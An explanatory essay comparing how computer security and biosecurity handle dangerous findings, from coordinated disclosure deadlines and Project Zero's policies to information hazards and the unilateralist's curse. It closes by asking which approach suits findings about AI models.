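# How computer security and biosecurity disclose dangerous findings, and which approach fits AI work

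## Two fields that treat dangerous findings differently

In security work, disclosure is the decision about whom to tell after discovering a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could use to cause harm. The discoverer may be a programmer who notices that a hospital's software lets strangers read its records, or a biologist whose experiment exposes a gap in the protection a vaccine gives. Either can tell nobody, a few people who might be able to act, or everyone. A public report reaches both the people who could repair the weakness and those who would exploit it.

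Computer security and biosecurity (the protection of people, animals and crops against the misuse of biology) mostly handle dangerous findings differently. Researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the vendor, the company or project that makes the software and can repair it, and publish after a set time, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Many people in biosecurity prefer to say nothing in public about a threat that nobody can fix. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) place fields on a spectrum from full publication to non-disclosure, with computer security towards the open end and biosecurity and nuclear security more secretive. People who study AI models now face the same decision about what to disclose, and can borrow from both fields.

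### Kaufman's comparison

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, drew the contrast most directly in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (August 2023). He listed three habits he considered good practice in computer security but bad practice in biosecurity.

One is openness. A good computer security researcher writes up a vulnerability in depth, including how they found it, so that readers learn to find others like it. If the vendor needs time, the researcher keeps the details quiet for a few months and goes public after, say, 90 days. (Kaufman calls this "full disclosure", a term that specialists usually keep for publishing everything at once, without waiting for a fix. What he describes is coordinated disclosure followed by a generous write-up.)

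Security researchers also routinely try to break into new systems in order to fix them. If they succeed by hand, they build a demonstration that does it in milliseconds. They also publish fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs to see what fails. The biological equivalent would be to defeat a defence against disease on purpose and then hand out tools for doing it faster.

The remaining habit Kaufman describes is unrestricted curiosity. Computer security researchers treat a hint of a vulnerability as a reason to investigate, and they ignore anyone who tells them "you don't need to know that." In the biosecurity circles Kaufman describes, people discourage one another from looking for vulnerabilities at all. So the two cultures disagree about what to look for and which tools to build, as well as what to publish.

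Kaufman calls the effect of computer security's culture "tremendously positive", and notes that people in the field defend it fiercely against vendors who try to hide flaws or silence researchers. A newcomer from computing may find biosecurity's reticence "potentially rotten" because, in their old field, the people urging silence often had something to hide.

He explains the reticence with a thought experiment in which the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988, never happened, and neither did the later worms Blaster and Samy. A few people independently discovered SQL injection, a basic type of attack on the databases behind websites, but kept it to themselves. Computer security never developed as a field. Automation went ahead anyway, and this world has driverless cars, robot surgeons and software agents acting for people, all about as secure as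 the original Sendmail, an early email program notorious for its security holes. The programmers who wrote the software left long ago, and no one understands it anymore. A determined attacker could do enormous damage, but none tries because the people with the skill are busy with more rewarding work.

Kaufman says only that introducing modern computer security culture into that world "would not go well", but the steps are easy to fill in. Researchers would find vulnerabilities everywhere, since nobody had looked before. They would give vendors 90 days to fix them, and the vendors would miss the deadline because they no longer understand their own products. The detailed write-ups would then reach people who could never have found the flaws themselves, and the published tools would remove the effort that had been the world's main protection. In the real world, computers were first attacked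 when much less depended on them, and people developed habits of repair as that dependence grew. Biology had no such early period, since people have always depended completely on their bodies, and it has no vendor who can be asked to fix a flaw.

Such a world probably could not stay quiet for long, but the thought experiment is only meant to show that habits which make one world safer could wreck another.

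### Why the difference exists

Kaufman attributes most of the cultural gap to what people can do once they know about a vulnerability. In computer security, the companies responsible can repair their systems, and years of disclosure have helped build a norm that they should do so promptly. Developers can avoid repeating the flaw in new software, and users have many effective and reasonably cheap ways to protect themselves. In biology, there is no vendor to make the repair. A specific fix can take years, a fully general one may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime could be enormously expensive.

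Shevlane and Dafoe had reached a compatible view three years earlier, and more systematically. They weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The benefit to defenders depends largely on whether an effective solution exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Some viruses have no comparable fix, and Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which no vaccine exists. They also consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a condition missing from Kaufman's list. Software has a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so withholding a single flaw hinders attackers less than withholding a discovery would.

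Neither account explains the difference by the severity of the harm, though most people would think of that first, because a pandemic can kill millions while a software flaw usually costs money. On Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, greater potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure, whether that effect is good or bad. A more dangerous flaw is therefore a stronger reason to publish if publication would lead to a quick and complete repair, and a reason to withhold the finding only if it would not.

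A dispute about door locks is a useful check on Kaufman's explanation, because it involves neither software nor disease. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a weakness in the master-key systems that apartment buildings, offices and hotels use. There was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this as a clash of cultures, in which Blaze brought the customs of a field where flaws are easy to fix into a trade where they are not. It is a single case, but it fits Kaufman's explanation well, since the locksmiths could not easily patch their products and preferred secrecy.

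Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that slogans spread between fields more easily than the conditions that justify them. "Let the users decide for themselves" is an attractive principle when users have options to choose between, but where no good protection exists, following it leaves them with a problem they can't solve.

### Information hazards and dual-use

The term "information hazard" is common in biosecurity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it, and *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes but is otherwise very broad. It covers the design of a nuclear weapon, an unpatched flaw in a bank's website, and a burglar's knowledge of when a family will be out.

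Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can create risk. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even if it is already published. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless options, and a list of the threats that most worry experts would shorten the search. This explains why people in biosecurity are reluctant to discuss material that anyone could look up, a reluctance many people in computer security find absurd.

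Calling a finding an information hazard means that spreading it could do harm. That does not settle what to do with it, because the benefits of spreading it may be larger. Bostrom expressly declines to weigh the harms of information against its benefits. He also notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea into biology and argued that information is increasingly a greater security concern than physical samples. Institutions now use the idea too. A team at the research organisation RAND wrote *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) for decisions about their own publications. It adopts Bostrom's definition but narrows it, because most information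 could conceivably help somebody do harm. Its "information hazard of concern" is information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to the public, agriculture, the environment or national security.

"Dual-use" is an older, related term. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies it to knowledge, methods, products or technologies that come from peaceful and legitimate research but that others may turn to harmful purposes. The term describes the thing itself, while "information hazard" describes the risk of spreading it, so knowledge of how a virus infects cells is dual-use whether or not anyone publishes it. Lewis and colleagues stress that biology has no clear line between safe and dangerous knowledge. A harmless-looking discovery about a common drug might help a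 malicious reader, and an alarming result might prompt someone to develop a defence. A rule of publishing safe work and withholding the rest therefore has no obvious cutoff.

### Whose biosecurity culture?

Most biologists do not share the culture that Kaufman defends. In a closing note, he says he means the norms common among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and among others who see the world similarly. Biology also has an older set of norms, from the time when the main threats were natural. If the only threats are natural, publication informs only the defenders, so there is no reason to delay it, even for 90 days. Kaufman describes these older norms as more open than computer security's, and as a very poor fit for a world in which people might misuse biology on purpose.

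The history supports his view that biology has been open. *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*, written by a committee of the US National Academies after the anthrax letters of 2001, compared the life sciences with fields that had long dealt with secrecy. In nuclear physics, US law treats information about weapons as "born classified", even when a private researcher produces it. Biologists had no such tradition. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme around 1970, and most of the money for the life sciences came from civilian agencies. The committee found no established culture of working with the national security community among life scientists. The volume of papers would also have made screening difficult. The leading cryptography journal published about 20 papers a year, while the journals of the American Society for Microbiology alone published 6,000.

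Career incentives also favor openness. Funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public, and Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that scientists chose not to publish. There are also good reasons for openness. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) want tighter control of a dangerous subset of research, but they expect more openness in most biological research to improve society's ability to deal with biological threats by making science more reliable and efficient.

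Much of biology's norm of open publication survives. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) reports that there is still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of such research, and that many journals' checks are voluntary and inconsistent. The United States tightened its rules in July 2026, mainly through funding. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, the new policy bars federal money for the riskiest work and is not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish basic or applied research. A biologist from an ordinary university laboratory might find the culture Kaufman describes as strange as a programmer does.

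Kaufman himself says that computer security was not always open and is not open everywhere. Cryptography, the science of codes, belonged to governments for centuries. In the late 1980s the US government tried to make academic cryptographers submit their papers to the National Security Agency for vetting. The cryptographers replied that a well-designed system keeps only its key secret and benefits when outsiders attack everything else. The government backed down. Under the informal arrangement that followed, according to the National Academies, cryptographers often sent their work to the agency before publication, which made their field more guarded on this point than most of biology.

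Disclosure practices still vary within computer security, and they are changing. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (May 2026), Kaufman contrasts coordinated disclosure with a practice common among developers of the Linux operating system, who quickly fix a flaw in public without drawing attention to its importance for security. He argues that AI is undermining both, because it can recognise the significance of a quiet fix and because many groups now use it to search the same software for flaws. He now leans towards very short embargoes, the agreed periods in which those who know of a vulnerability keep it secret. The three reasons in his 2023 essay still apply, although its 90-day period quickly became outdated, because they concern whether anyone can repair the flaw or protect against it, not how long everyone should wait.

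### The question for AI

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared misuse. It borrowed a term from computer security to describe the gradual release, calling it "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them also appealed to computer security practice, objecting that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

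Shevlane and Dafoe thought the analogy with computer security needed more scrutiny than it was getting. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no vendor can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

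Their argument was about AI research in general, and a finding about a particular model may be quite different. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight, much as a software vendor can patch its product. A developer that has released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall or repair the copies. The finding might be a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, or an ability that could help someone cause severe harm. Neither computer security's approach nor biosecurity's fits all of these cases. The choice for each finding depends on whether and how soon someone can repair the weakness, whether developers can keep it out of the next model, whether the people at risk can protect themselves cheaply, and whether someone else would have found it anyway.

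## How coordinated disclosure works in computer security

Consider again the programmer who notices that a hospital's records software lets strangers read patients' files. The vendor can repair the software and the hospital can install the repair, but the programmer can do neither. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated disclosure as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking two questions: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, a US government-funded group that has handled such reports for more than 25 years.)

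### One report, step by step

The programmer first has to confirm the flaw without doing damage. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published guidance for vendors with partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* recommends letting outsiders test as widely as possible, but only as far as needed to prove that a flaw exists. Copying the hospital's database would go too far. The programmer could also choose not to report the flaw, since CERT/CC knows of no rule that requires people who find flaws to report them.

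If the programmer goes on, they report the flaw privately to the vendor, describing it and usually including a small demonstration that it is real. This gives the vendor a chance to fix its product before attackers learn of the flaw. The programmer can expect public credit and sometimes a payment. Often, though, nobody answers. RCE Security, a small security firm, says in its *Disclosure Policy* that in 95% of its past cases, vendors who stayed silent for the first 14 days never replied. CISA and its partners suggest that vendors acknowledge a report within two or three business days.

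Some vendors respond to a report by threatening to sue, and inexperienced ones may mistake an innocent question about payment for attempted extortion. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises anyone dealing with a vendor known for retaliation to report anonymously, go through a coordinator who withholds the reporter's name, or publish without the vendor.

After reading the report, the vendor's engineers try to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is. They may conclude that it is harmless or not worth fixing, in which case CERT/CC considers the reporter's obligation to the vendor over. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, publishes the details of any report that a vendor declines to act on. Project Zero (2019) says this practice has made vendors assess its reports much more carefully, because a vendor that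 dismisses a real flaw will soon see the details published.

The vendor, or a coordinator if the vendor lacks the authority, also assigns the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have a CVE identifier. When federal rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in that database. Commercial scanning tools rely on the same identifiers. A hospital could therefore run a scan, patch everything on the list and still be exposed to a flaw that has no identifier.

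Vendors often treat the embargo as a contract, which CERT/CC calls a mistake. The reporter has noticed a fact about a product and may tell anyone, and attackers haven't agreed to the embargo. If the news leaks or someone starts using the flaw, CERT/CC advises ending the embargo immediately and publishing whatever guidance exists, even if the patch is unfinished. A second, independent report is less urgent, but it means the flaw is easier to find than the vendor thought, so the vendor should consider moving faster. AI-assisted searching has made these duplicate reports more common.

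The vendor's programmers write the patch, and the reporter, who may know the flaw better than they do, can check it. Checking is worthwhile because Project Zero has seen several first attempts that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. If a patch will take too long, the vendor may offer a mitigation, such as a filter on network traffic, which makes an attack harder but leaves the faulty code in place. CERT/CC suggests granting a vendor's request for more time if the vendor has cooperated and can explain the delay, but not if it has had ample time and done little.

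The patch should come with an advisory, a public notice of which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and what customers should do. CISA and its partners discourage vendors from fixing a flaw without announcing it, partly because customers are much less likely to install an update if nobody has told them it matters.

The reporter then usually publishes the technical details. Other researchers learn from them, and defenders can test whether the patch works. Attackers can read them too, but Project Zero argues that secrecy at this stage mostly hurts defenders. Skilled attackers work out what changed by comparing the software before and after the patch, but defenders such as hospital technicians don't have time to do that.

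The hospital's patient files aren't safe until the hospital installs the patch. Unless the software updates itself, neither the reporter nor the vendor controls this step, and it can take longer than all the others.

### When many vendors share a flaw

The flaw in the records software may come from a library, a piece of ready-made code that many other products also contain. The library's developer then has to write the fix, and every company that uses the library has to build it into its own product. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls this a vertical supply chain and gives Android phones as an example. A fix might pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer and then to the mobile network before it reached anyone's phone, and it became less likely to arrive with each handover.

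If a fault is in a shared technical standard, or if many programmers copied the same bad example, there is no single fix to pass along, and each vendor has to write its own. CERT/CC once found more than 23,000 Android apps that made the same kind of mistake in handling secure connections, and contacted thousands of vendors. It still ranks a 2002 case among the most complex it has coordinated. In that case, many companies' products had flaws in how they implemented a protocol for managing network equipment.

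Communication alone becomes a problem at this scale. *N* participants form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so ten organisations make 45 pairs and forty make 780. CERT/CC has therefore traditionally acted as a central contact, so that each participant needs to communicate only with CERT/CC.

A reporter who wants this help sends the case to CERT/CC, which checks it and may decline, for instance because the flaw is minor or CERT/CC's staff are too busy. If it accepts, CERT/CC contacts the vendor and plans to publish, typically 45 days after its first attempt at contact. It helps the vendor develop and test the patch, and tries to share the patch privately with other companies that depend on it. One or two weeks before publication, it usually sends the vendor and the reporter a draft of its notice for comment. CERT/CC decides what appears on its own site and when, but the reporter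 still owns the finding and may publish at any time.

When a case involves many companies, the fix takes longer, which is a reason to extend the embargo. But each additional company is another possible source of a leak. CERT/CC advises considering shorter embargoes for these cases. Early notice can also be unfair, because a company that gets it can protect its customers while its competitors' customers stay exposed.

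Practitioners disagree about how widely to share a finding before publication. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows early sharing with outside experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure if CERT/CC trusts them and they can contribute to a solution. Project Zero declines requests for early access by default because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, allows it to give details to its own customers while the vendor is still working on a patch. This helps protect those customers, but it also means that more people know about the vulnerability before it is fixed.

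### From full disclosure to deadlines

The routine above works only if the vendor cooperates, and for a long time many vendors had little reason to, since private reports were easy to ignore. Some researchers responded with full disclosure, publishing everything at once to force the vendor to act. A press report circulated on the Information Security News mailing list in 2000 described some well-known bug hunters who gave companies only a few hours' notice, though many others preferred to work quietly with the vendor. CERT/CC was more cautious and did not publish unpatched flaws.

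In October 2000, CERT/CC changed its policy and announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed, apart from exceptional cases (CERT/CC, 2000). It explained that when no responsible body publishes flaws, the people who find them often feel that they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC still refused to publish exploits, the programs that demonstrate an attack.

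A year later, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, attacked full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He was writing after a run of destructive computer worms, such as Code Red and Nimda, and he blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He wrote that every worm used a flaw for which such instructions were already circulating widely, and that some even contained the same code and file names. He also thought the instructions did nothing for defenders. An administrator, he argued, needs to know which patch to install but not how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

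Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor about a flaw, wait for the patch, and then describe the danger and the remedy without explaining how to carry out the attack. Critics thought Microsoft was shifting the blame for its own products. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* mocked the idea that researchers could simply report a problem privately to Microsoft and rely on it to patch promptly.

Culp had strong evidence that published exploit code helped the people who wrote the worms, since they had plainly copied it. But he also reported that vendors had released the relevant patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and that few people had installed them. Delaying publication until a patch existed would therefore not have stopped the worms, though withholding the exploit code might have. His essay offered no remedy for the researchers' main complaint, that vendors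 failed to act on private reports. It described what a researcher should do while a vendor works on a patch, but not what to do if the vendor never finishes it.

A deadline answers that complaint by letting the researcher publish once it passes, even if the vendor has not responded. It also gives the vendor a period of secrecy that full disclosure would not. Organisations have never agreed on how long the deadline should be. CERT/CC still aims for 45 days, VulnCheck allows 120, and RCE Security publishes after 14 days if the vendor does not respond.

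The deadline gives a vendor a reason to repair a flaw promptly. Without it, postponing the repair saves the vendor's engineers time, while the risk falls on customers who don't know about the flaw. A vendor that misses the deadline can expect its customers, its competitors and the press to learn that it left customers exposed. But the vendor has no reason to believe this will happen if the researcher always grants another month. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 flaws for which users had no patch. Each of those put some users at risk, but together they made the threat of publication credible for the two thousand or so other reports.

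### Evidence on patch speed

The most direct estimate of the effect is now old. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws. They estimated that making a flaw public made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing the patch on any given day, disclosure would raise the chance to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20.

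The result is harder to interpret because researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish early. They may publish because attacks have begun, in which case the vendor would have hurried anyway. The study is good evidence that publicity made vendors act faster in the early years of the deadline system, but the software business has changed a great deal since, so the multiplier may not hold today.

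Project Zero's records are newer, though they have no comparison group. Before the 90-day deadline, its members had tried for more than a decade to let vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, including those fixed during a 14-day extension. Project Zero introduced the extension in 2015 for vendors about to release a patch. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted from then until July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Over seven years, one vendor became 40% faster at fixing flaws in the same product, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

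Some of this improvement would probably have happened without Project Zero, as the whole industry took security more seriously. But it is hard to explain by general progress alone why vendors went from fixing bugs in six months or never to nearly always fixing them within about 100 days. Many fixes also arrived in the two-week extension, which suggests that vendors were working to the deadline. They may have met it partly by delaying work on other people's reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline.

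The latest figures come from Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports. On 3 November 2026 it included 57 reports from that year with a recorded time to fix. The times ranged from the same day to 101 days, with a median of 42. The median makes vendors look somewhat faster than they are, because it leaves out 44 reports that were still open and six whose deadlines had passed without a fix. Five of those six concerned Android or Pixel phones, Google's own products. The list also has a column for the first known user device to receive protection, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports, so Project Zero can measure how fast vendors write patches much better than how fast users benefit from them.

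### Project Zero's current policy

That gap led Project Zero to change its practice in July 2025. Willis (2025), announcing the change, noted that the team increasingly studied components, such as chips and their drivers, that other companies build into their products. A component's maker might finish a fix while the phone manufacturers that needed it did not know a problem existed. Project Zero therefore began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical detail. A phone manufacturer that sees its supplier on the list can ask when to expect a patch.

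Willis did not expect the notices to help attackers, because Project Zero would still wait until the deadline to publish anything that could materially help someone find the flaw. He conceded that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors who have no other companies to warn. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change and pointed out that Google is not a neutral party. It competes with many of the companies it names. The overdue Android and Pixel reports offer some reassurance, since they show that Project Zero lists Google's failures too.

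The early notices continue, but Project Zero replaced the rest of its policy on 13 November 2026. Under the old rule, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch. Under the new rule, called "Full 90", Project Zero publishes the details 90 days after the report, whatever happens in the meantime. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

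Silvanovich (2026) gives the reasons in *Policy and Disclosure*. AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo, and they can now turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. The extra 30 days no longer offered much more than a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

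Under the new rule, the earlier a vendor releases a patch, the longer users have to install it before the details appear. If the vendor releases a patch on day 47, users have 43 days, compared with 30 under the old policy. If it releases the patch on day 90, they have none. This gives vendors an incentive to leave time for installation as well as to fix the bug, which matters because the worms Culp described did their damage where users hadn't installed available patches.

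Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* includes a few exceptions. Project Zero publishes after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and immediately if someone else has made the details public. A vendor can also ask for earlier publication. Project Zero may delay if disclosure would probably cause very widespread harm that waiting could prevent, but it has done so only five times in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws that it kept quiet for 216 days.

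A flaw's severity does not affect Project Zero's deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much an attack would harm users, not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Project Zero reports only serious flaws, so the rule would be harder to defend for a team that also reported trivial ones.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried most that an immediate switch to shorter periods would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their procedures. They also warned that engineers would drop work on more dangerous problems to meet the deadline, and that a vendor facing an impossible date might stop trying to meet it. Project Zero phased in the change to address these concerns, but the schedule is still demanding. Of the 57 reports with a recorded time to fix in 2026, vendors fixed 36 within 60 days and only 19 within 30. Unless vendors become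 much faster, Project Zero will soon publish far more unpatched flaws than it ever has.

It used to defend publishing such flaws by arguing that disclosing a few barely helped attackers, because turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort. That argument is also hard to defend now that AI does much of that work. The case for shorter deadlines rests instead on the likelihood that attackers will find the flaws anyway.

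### Safe harbour and secrecy agreements

Coordinated disclosure doesn't work if the programmer is too frightened to write to the vendor. Testing someone else's system can break laws against hacking, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even if the tester means well. Vendors can reduce this risk by publishing a safe harbour, a promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The sample wording from CISA and its partners also commits the vendor to speak up for the researcher if somebody else sues. But the vendor's promise doesn't bind others, so if the programmer had tested the software on the hospital's own server, the hospital could still object.

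Some governments also regulate disclosure. France has given reporters a legal safe harbour since 2016, but according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, it covers only those who act in good faith and report exclusively to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. It would offer little protection to a researcher who also intends to publish. US civilian agencies must publish a disclosure policy under CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to have one by December 2027. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that following such a procedure also helps reporters show that they acted in good faith.

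Many vendors now pay for reports through bug bounties, and some pay only if the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement. Unlike an embargo, which ends on a known date, such an agreement can let the vendor decide whether the public ever hears about the flaw. The vendor can then safely ignore the report, as it could ignore private reports in the 1990s. If it stays silent, customers can't tell whether they were exposed, and other companies with the same mistake in their products get no warning. CISA and its partners suggest that vendors consider bounties, but they advise against blanket secrecy agreements and tell vendors to check that any outside company running a bounty for them does not impose one. Researchers can refuse the money and publish, but this is harder for those who need the income or the legal protection that may come with it. Some AI companies attach similar conditions to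 their bounties.

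## How biosecurity keeps dangerous findings quiet

A biology student who thinks of a new way to start an epidemic has no vendor to report it to, as a security researcher usually does with a software flaw. The biosecurity community, as Kaufman described it in 2023, instead has informal habits, most of which apply long before anyone has a finding to publish.

*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) records many of these habits for newcomers in reading groups. The 2024 version is for an introductory course that the training organisation BlueDot Impact runs. Bakerlee and Alexanian call the guidance a work in progress rather than a policy, and expect some experienced colleagues to disagree with parts of it.

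### From a worrying idea to a phone call

Bakerlee and Alexanian ask groups not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm with biology, even as red-teaming, which means thinking like an attacker to find weaknesses. A group that needs an example can use a well-documented one, such as smallpox or the Soviet weapons programme. It can also discuss an imaginary virus that is extremely deadly and contagious, as long as nobody speculates about the biology that would make it so. Much useful work doesn't depend on a particular threat, since cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment would help against many diseases.

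They generally give the same advice to small groups of trusted people, because it is hard to tell who deserves trust. One of their examples is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed vetting but spied for Moscow. They are less worried about ordinary laboratory work. Nearly all of it is dual-use to some degree, so a student probably shouldn't panic if their thesis is no easier to misuse than most.

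Lewis and colleagues recommend that laboratory scientists judge the hazard before doing an experiment where possible, since a late attempt to suppress a result can draw attention to it. They suggest asking how much the result would add to what is already public. If an attacker would need several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to publish. It may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result.

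A student who has the idea anyway should keep it out of casual writing. Bakerlee and Alexanian invite people to contact them with concerns, but ask that emails and web forms leave out sensitive details. If the details matter, they can arrange a safer way to talk, such as a phone call. An email is easy to forward, and it stays in an inbox that someone may later break into.

The student should then ask someone more experienced before doing anything significant, such as publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon. That person may know that the idea is old or wrong, or that somebody is already working on a defence.

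If the idea is new and serious, only people who can do something about it should hear the details. Eleven biosecurity experts describe how they make such decisions in *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Expert 10 asks whether sharing is necessary to prompt action, whether the listener has the power to act, and whether they can be discreet. If any answer is no, this expert thinks hard about whether to speak and often consults colleagues first. Lewis and colleagues recommend more generally that people choose the form of disclosure that most favours defenders over attackers, which may mean checking the identity of everyone who gets access.

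In public, the student should state the concern in general terms. Bakerlee and Alexanian think it is safe to say that some companies that make DNA to order do not screen orders properly, but not safe to name them. Expert 6 might give national security officials a detailed account, give other biosecurity specialists a more generic one, and not mention deliberate misuse to the public.

Conversations will still drift towards dangerous subjects. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest that anyone in a group should feel free to interrupt, or to change the subject without saying why if objecting openly would draw attention to the dangerous part.

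Unlike coordinated disclosure, this procedure sets no deadline for the people who hear the idea to act on it. If they do nothing, the student still gains no right to publish.

### Why silence is the default

Unlike a decision to keep quiet, publication can't be reversed, and the published information may become more dangerous with time. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out in their essay *Bioinfohazards* that putting the smallpox genome online was not particularly dangerous at the time, because nobody could yet build an organism from its genetic sequence. Later technology changed that. Anyone deciding whether to publish therefore has to guess what readers will be able to do in ten or twenty years.

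Public concern can also draw attackers to a weapon. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to an associate that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. Lewis and colleagues give an older example. When the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful and began developing its own.

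The al-Qaeda case is good evidence that public warnings can attract attackers, but the claim that attracted al-Zawahiri was misleading. Atanda and colleagues report that al-Qaeda worked from published scientific papers and set up a rudimentary laboratory, but never carried out the large-scale attack it planned. This fits Expert 5's view in the 80,000 Hours interviews that exciting stories about garage-built superweapons inspire attackers, and that an honest account of the expense, the years of work and the likelihood of getting caught would put them off.

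Expert 11 worries more about revealing that something is possible at all, which was one of the most closely guarded secrets of the atomic bomb in the early 1940s. Both views may be right, but for different cases. Describing the difficulties could discourage people from trying a well-known method that rarely works, but it would help little if the idea were new and the remaining steps were easy.

Bakerlee and Alexanian use a made-up example to show how much a few years of secrecy might reduce risk. They imagine a new weapon design that represents 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years if nobody publishes it now. Publishing it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, or 50% longer. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

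That is correct only if 5% is the chance that this design causes a catastrophe. If it is the design's share of the total risk, as the wording suggests, the total rises by one part in 40, for instance from 10% to 10.25%. The calculation also leaves out anything defenders might do with the extra ten years. It does show that publishing the design now isn't justified just because someone else will probably find it eventually.

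### The unilateralist's curse

The discoverer may also misjudge whether publication would help, and this problem gets worse as more people make the same discovery. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take an action, it tends to happen too often, because the person most optimistic about its effects decides whether it happens.

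Say ten scientists independently discover something that would do more harm than good if published. All ten care only about the public interest, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes, which is enough to cause the harm. With 25 scientists, that chance would be about 72%. To bring the risk for the group of ten down to 5%, each scientist would have to cut their chance of error to about 0.5%.

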